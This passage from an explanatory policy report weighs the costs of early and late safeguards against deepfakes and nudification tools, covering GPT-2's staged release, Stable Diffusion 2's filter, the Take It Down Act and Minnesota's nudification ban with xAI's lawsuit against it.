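Start dates are open to dispute even for famous cases. If Grok's lag began with the "spicy" video setting of August 2025, xAI took about five months to restrict sexual images rather than three weeks. The start date for early voice cloning is the date of Lyrebird's announcement, because it is unclear when the public could first use a good enough tool. Larger collections of incidents have the same problem. Allmendinger and colleagues could date the start of the harm in 1,036 of their incidents, but for the other 865 they had only the date under which a database listed the event. Their main results hold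 with either date, but lags calculated in days or weeks would be much more sensitive to the difference.

The fast cases also usually had several advantages at once, which weakens the tests of causes. In the robocall case, an old statute applied, a regulator could interpret it, the call imitated the president's voice, an election was imminent, and the provider of the hosted tool could suspend the user. Removing any one of these might have changed little. The experiment on X is the only comparison in which researchers controlled the conditions, and it tested one platform over three weeks.

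## What early and hasty safeguards cost

Most of the quick responses to deepfakes and voice cloning left gaps, and quick responses can also do harm. People who favor waiting point to delayed research, blocked art and laws that restrict lawful speech. Some of these problems come from acting before anyone has documented a harm, and others come from careless drafting after a scandal. Drafting mistakes are usually harder to undo, because a company can loosen a filter in days but a bad law may take years of litigation to overturn.

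### Holding back GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, in February 2019, it published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for misleading news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

OpenAI's follow-up report that month found no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, and the version released in August, about half its size, scored 6.72. For the last three months of the delay, OpenAI was therefore withholding a model whose text was only slightly more credible than that of the version already public. Two computer science graduates had also published their own copy of the full-size model in August, using about $50,000 of cloud computing.

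The delay may have discouraged some abusers, and nobody could observe all of them, so the lack of observed misuse doesn't show that the caution was pointless. OpenAI also used the time to study detection with outside researchers. Other academics waited up to nine months to examine the full model, a modest drawback that ended when OpenAI released the files.

### The backlash against Stable Diffusion 2

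Stability AI's caution caused it more trouble in November 2022, when it filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2. A classifier estimated how likely each picture was to be unsafe, and the company discarded everything above 10%, including pictures that the classifier considered 85% likely to be harmless. Users complained that the new model drew people badly.

Thirteen days after the release, Stability AI published version 2.1 and explained that the filter had removed many ordinary pictures of people. For the last part of version 2.1's training, the company raised the cut-off to 0.98, which excluded only pictures the classifier scored as almost certainly explicit. Much of the damage to ordinary users came from the original strict cut-off, which the company could have tested before release.

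The filter did not cause every complaint. Stability AI had also replaced the text encoder, and the new one had learned less about celebrities and living artists. Other users, some of them making lawful art, wanted nudity, which no cut-off could allow without weakening the safeguard.

### False alarms and lawful uses

Other filters have made similar mistakes. OpenAI found that its filters for DALL·E 2's training data cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14%, but "man" by only 6%. In October 2020, Instagram's automated nudity detection removed a Brazilian post with pictures of breast cancer symptoms, although the platform's rules allowed them.

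Developers seldom publish how often they refuse lawful requests, but early DALL·E 2 figures give a partial measure. Reviewers cleared about 1,050 of the images that OpenAI's system had flagged, or roughly one false alarm for every 2,900 images made. This rate is low, but it excludes requests that the filters refused before making an image.

The burden a filter puts on lawful users depends on how common abuse is among the requests it checks. Suppose a filter catches 95% of abusive requests and wrongly blocks 1% of lawful ones. If one request in 1,000 is abusive, then out of 100,000 requests the filter blocks 95 abusive ones and 999 lawful ones, more than ten lawful requests for each abusive one. If 40% are abusive, it blocks 38,000 abusive requests and 600 lawful ones. A filter on requests to undress someone in an uploaded photo would be closer to the second case, so it would wrongly block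 far fewer lawful requests for each abusive one it stopped than a filter on all requests that mention the body.

Withholding a voice tool causes a different harm by denying it to people who have lost their speech. OpenAI's partners used Voice Engine to restore a young patient's voice, but people outside the trial could not use it. Apple partly addressed this in 2023 with Personal Voice, which lets iPhone users copy their own voice by reading prompts aloud. It helps people who expect to lose their speech, but not those who have already lost it and have only old recordings.

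### Wrongful removals under the Take It Down Act

Most objections to the Take It Down Act concern its 48-hour removal duty. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, published on the day the duty began, criticizes the very short deadline, the lack of a right of appeal for users whose posts disappear, and the absence of a penalty for bad-faith requests. The National Law Review explains that a platform that removes lawful material is protected from liability even if the mistake later becomes clear. Because a platform risks a fine if it wrongly leaves an image up, its safest course is to remove anything doubtful.

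US copyright law has both of the missing protections. Users can contest a removal, and anyone who knowingly misrepresents an infringement can be sued. Even so, a 2016 study led by Jennifer Urban found that about one copyright removal request in 25 targeted material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work, and more than a quarter raised other doubts about their validity. Automated systems sent most of those requests, so the rate for intimate images could be quite different.

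The Act also requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, but *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a guide from the law firm Orrick, notes that the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is unclear. A cautious platform could loosen its hash matching and block more innocent pictures. Techdirt doubts that the duty to search for copies is constitutional, and points out that federal law does not require platforms to search even for child abuse images.

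Critics also fear selective enforcement. President Trump said he would use the Act against unflattering posts about himself, and Techdirt accuses the FTC's Republican leadership of pursuing an agenda against pornography and LGBTQ people. Techdirt expects queer and trans people and sex workers to be especially exposed. The FTC is not known to have sued a platform yet, so selective enforcement remains a risk rather than a documented pattern.

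The bill's Senate sponsors, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, presented it as narrowly tailored, partly because it covers a computer-generated image only if the image would look real to a reasonable person. A removal request must also include a signature and a statement of good faith. These limits address the objection to the criminal offence better than the objection to the removal duty, because a platform must decide within two days without a court to consult. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, defends the Act as a way to protect minors from exploitation and extortion.

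Techdirt asked platforms to publish how many removal requests they receive, how many they reject and how many posts they later restore. The Act does not require this, and there does not yet appear to be enough public data to estimate the rate of wrongful removal. Techdirt still thought the removal duty could do a lot of good, because many victims fear that anyone who searches for their name will find the images.

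Haste does not explain the Act's weaknesses well. Congress took about ten months to pass it, and civil society groups warned during negotiations that it could be abused. The sponsors had time to add an appeals process but did not.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota's ban shows that a law can target the right companies and still run into trouble. Legislators had considered a similar bill in early 2025, months before Grok's editing button existed, so the idea did not come from the scandal. But the hearing that started the ban towards passage was on 19 February 2026, and the governor signed it 77 days later. Its chief author, Jessica Hanson, told the committee, "We are already arriving too late to this work."

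The Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines nudifying as showing an intimate part that did not appear in an original picture of an identifiable person, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe it is that person's. The law bans tools that do this and forbids anyone to advertise them. It exempts tools that require substantial skill from the user, which protects ordinary photo editing.

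The person in the image can sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, so a thousand images could in theory cost a company $500 million.

xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It accepted that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping the spread of fake nudes made without consent, but argued that the law restricts far more speech than this requires. The table sets out its main objections and the replies in Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

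| xAI's objection | The state's reply | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| The ban covers people who agree, even users altering their own photos | An adult who wants a nude picture can take one | Exempt images whose subject has verifiably agreed |
| A company is liable even if it forbids and polices misuse | xAI can identify misuse but has failed to stop it | Add a defence for reasonable safeguards |
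| The ban covers shirtless men and pictures without nudity | People should choose which parts of themselves to show | Shorten the list of intimate parts |
| It has no exemptions for art, medicine or politics | Users can make such pictures with tools that need skill, and obvious satire falls outside the definition | Add specific exemptions |
| It covers images nobody shares | The harm occurs when the tool makes the image | None that both sides would accept |

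The state's reply on safeguards has the strongest factual support. xAI itself reported suspending 50,000 accounts and sending 70,000 reports to the US hotline for child exploitation in 2026. The state's reply on consent is weaker. Someone planning surgery might reasonably want a realistic picture of how they would look afterwards, which no camera can take. The reply on satire also fails if the joke depends on a realistic picture.

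Minnesota's legislators had a model for a narrower law. According to Masnick's *Nudify stories*, the state's highest court in 2020 upheld an earlier law against sharing private sexual images. The court relied on that law's requirements of intent and lack of consent, its seven exemptions and its restriction to private matters. The new ban has none of these except a limited protection for skilled work.

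The case depends largely on whether the ban regulates speech or a product. If it restricts speech because of its content, the state must show that it chose the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Minnesota argues that the law regulates what a tool can do, which would subject it to an easier test. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August.

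On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law but did not decide whether it violates free speech, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). He reasoned that xAI's wait of nearly three months before suing suggested it did not face irreparable harm, and that the public interest favoured a law that 197 legislators had supported and one had opposed, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026).

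In a post collected in Masnick and Moody's *Nudification stories*, Masnick objects that three months is a normal amount of time to prepare a constitutional case. He also fears that a higher court will eventually strike down the law, leaving people thinking that courts approve of nudify apps.

The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, suspended Minnesota's ban on AI nudification on 2 October while xAI appeals. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so it is little help in predicting how the appeal will end. The law had been in force for two months. Ticong's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (2026) reports that xAI had changed Grok in Minnesota before the September ruling. The ban therefore had some effect before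 anyone enforced it, but its suspension removes the legal reason to keep that change.

The appeal appeared to be undecided in early December. Kosseff (2026) explains in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* that it may settle what an AI company must know or intend before a state can hold it liable. Arkansas is in the same circuit, so the ruling could affect its law on developers who lack reasonable safeguards. That law has a better chance of surviving because a careful developer can comply with it.

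### What delay costs the people in the pictures

The costs of acting early have to be compared with the number of people harmed during a delay. In a 2024 survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues, 2.2% said that someone had targeted them with synthetic intimate images. Thorn's 2025 survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 found a higher rate, about 6%. The two surveys asked different groups different questions, so the gap doesn't measure growth. Both miss people who don't know a fake of them exists. One woman quoted in the Minnesota brief didn't learn of hers for more than seven months.

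In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, 15% of high school students said they knew of a sexual deepfake from the previous school year that depicted someone connected with their school. Boys in several states had shared fakes of classmates at lunch, on the school bus and in group chats, according to material submitted to Minnesota's legislators. A school can discipline those boys, but the girls they targeted still have to share classrooms with people who have seen the pictures.

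Three women told the Minnesota committee that a man they had trusted had made sexual fakes of them and dozens of others. One, who was six months pregnant, stopped going to work because she did not know who had seen the images. Another was afraid to leave her house for weeks and expects to have to tell prospective employers about the fakes. The third missed two months of work, spent her savings and went into debt, partly to help find and warn the other women. Advocates chose these accounts for a hearing, so they don't show the average effect, but they include losses that a count of images leaves out.

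Some victims also withdraw from public life. An Indian investigative journalist wrote in 2018 that she had begun to censor herself after a fake pornographic video of her circulated. Free speech can therefore suffer either way, since a law may lead to the removal of lawful posts and unrestrained abuse may silence its targets.

Late safeguards can cost companies too. The Minnesota brief reports that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from lawsuits over Grok and other claims.

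### Which costs better design can reduce

Without waiting for someone to be harmed, developers can reduce many filtering errors by testing a filter's cut-off on ordinary pictures before release and correcting it quickly. They can also apply the strictest checks where abuse is concentrated, such as the editing of uploaded photos.

Congress could add appeals, a penalty for knowingly false requests and mandatory reporting of removal statistics to the Take It Down Act without extending its 48-hour removal deadline. On appeal, a post should return only after a person has reviewed the case. Under copyright law, a contested post normally returns after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues, and applying that rule to a nude image would force a victim to sue to keep it offline.

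Minnesota could similarly cover toolmakers without making careful companies liable for every failure. The British offence has a defence for those who took all reasonable steps, and the EU ban exempts general tools with adequate safeguards. But with such a defence, someone harmed by a careful company's rare mistake might recover nothing from that company.

Other trade-offs would remain even if the rules were well drafted. A picture seldom shows whether its subject consented, so any removal deadline will cause some wrongful removals or leave some abuse online. An image model trained without nudes will be less useful to artists who paint them, and a strict consent check for voice cloning will exclude some patients who can no longer speak.

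Some of these losses are more serious than others. An artist can use another tool and a platform can restore a post, but nobody can recall a fake that has spread through a school. That difference justifies accepting some mistakes from a narrow safeguard, such as refusing to undress people in uploaded photos. It is a weaker argument for broad rules, because their mistakes also affect political speech, medicine and art that have little to do with the abuse.
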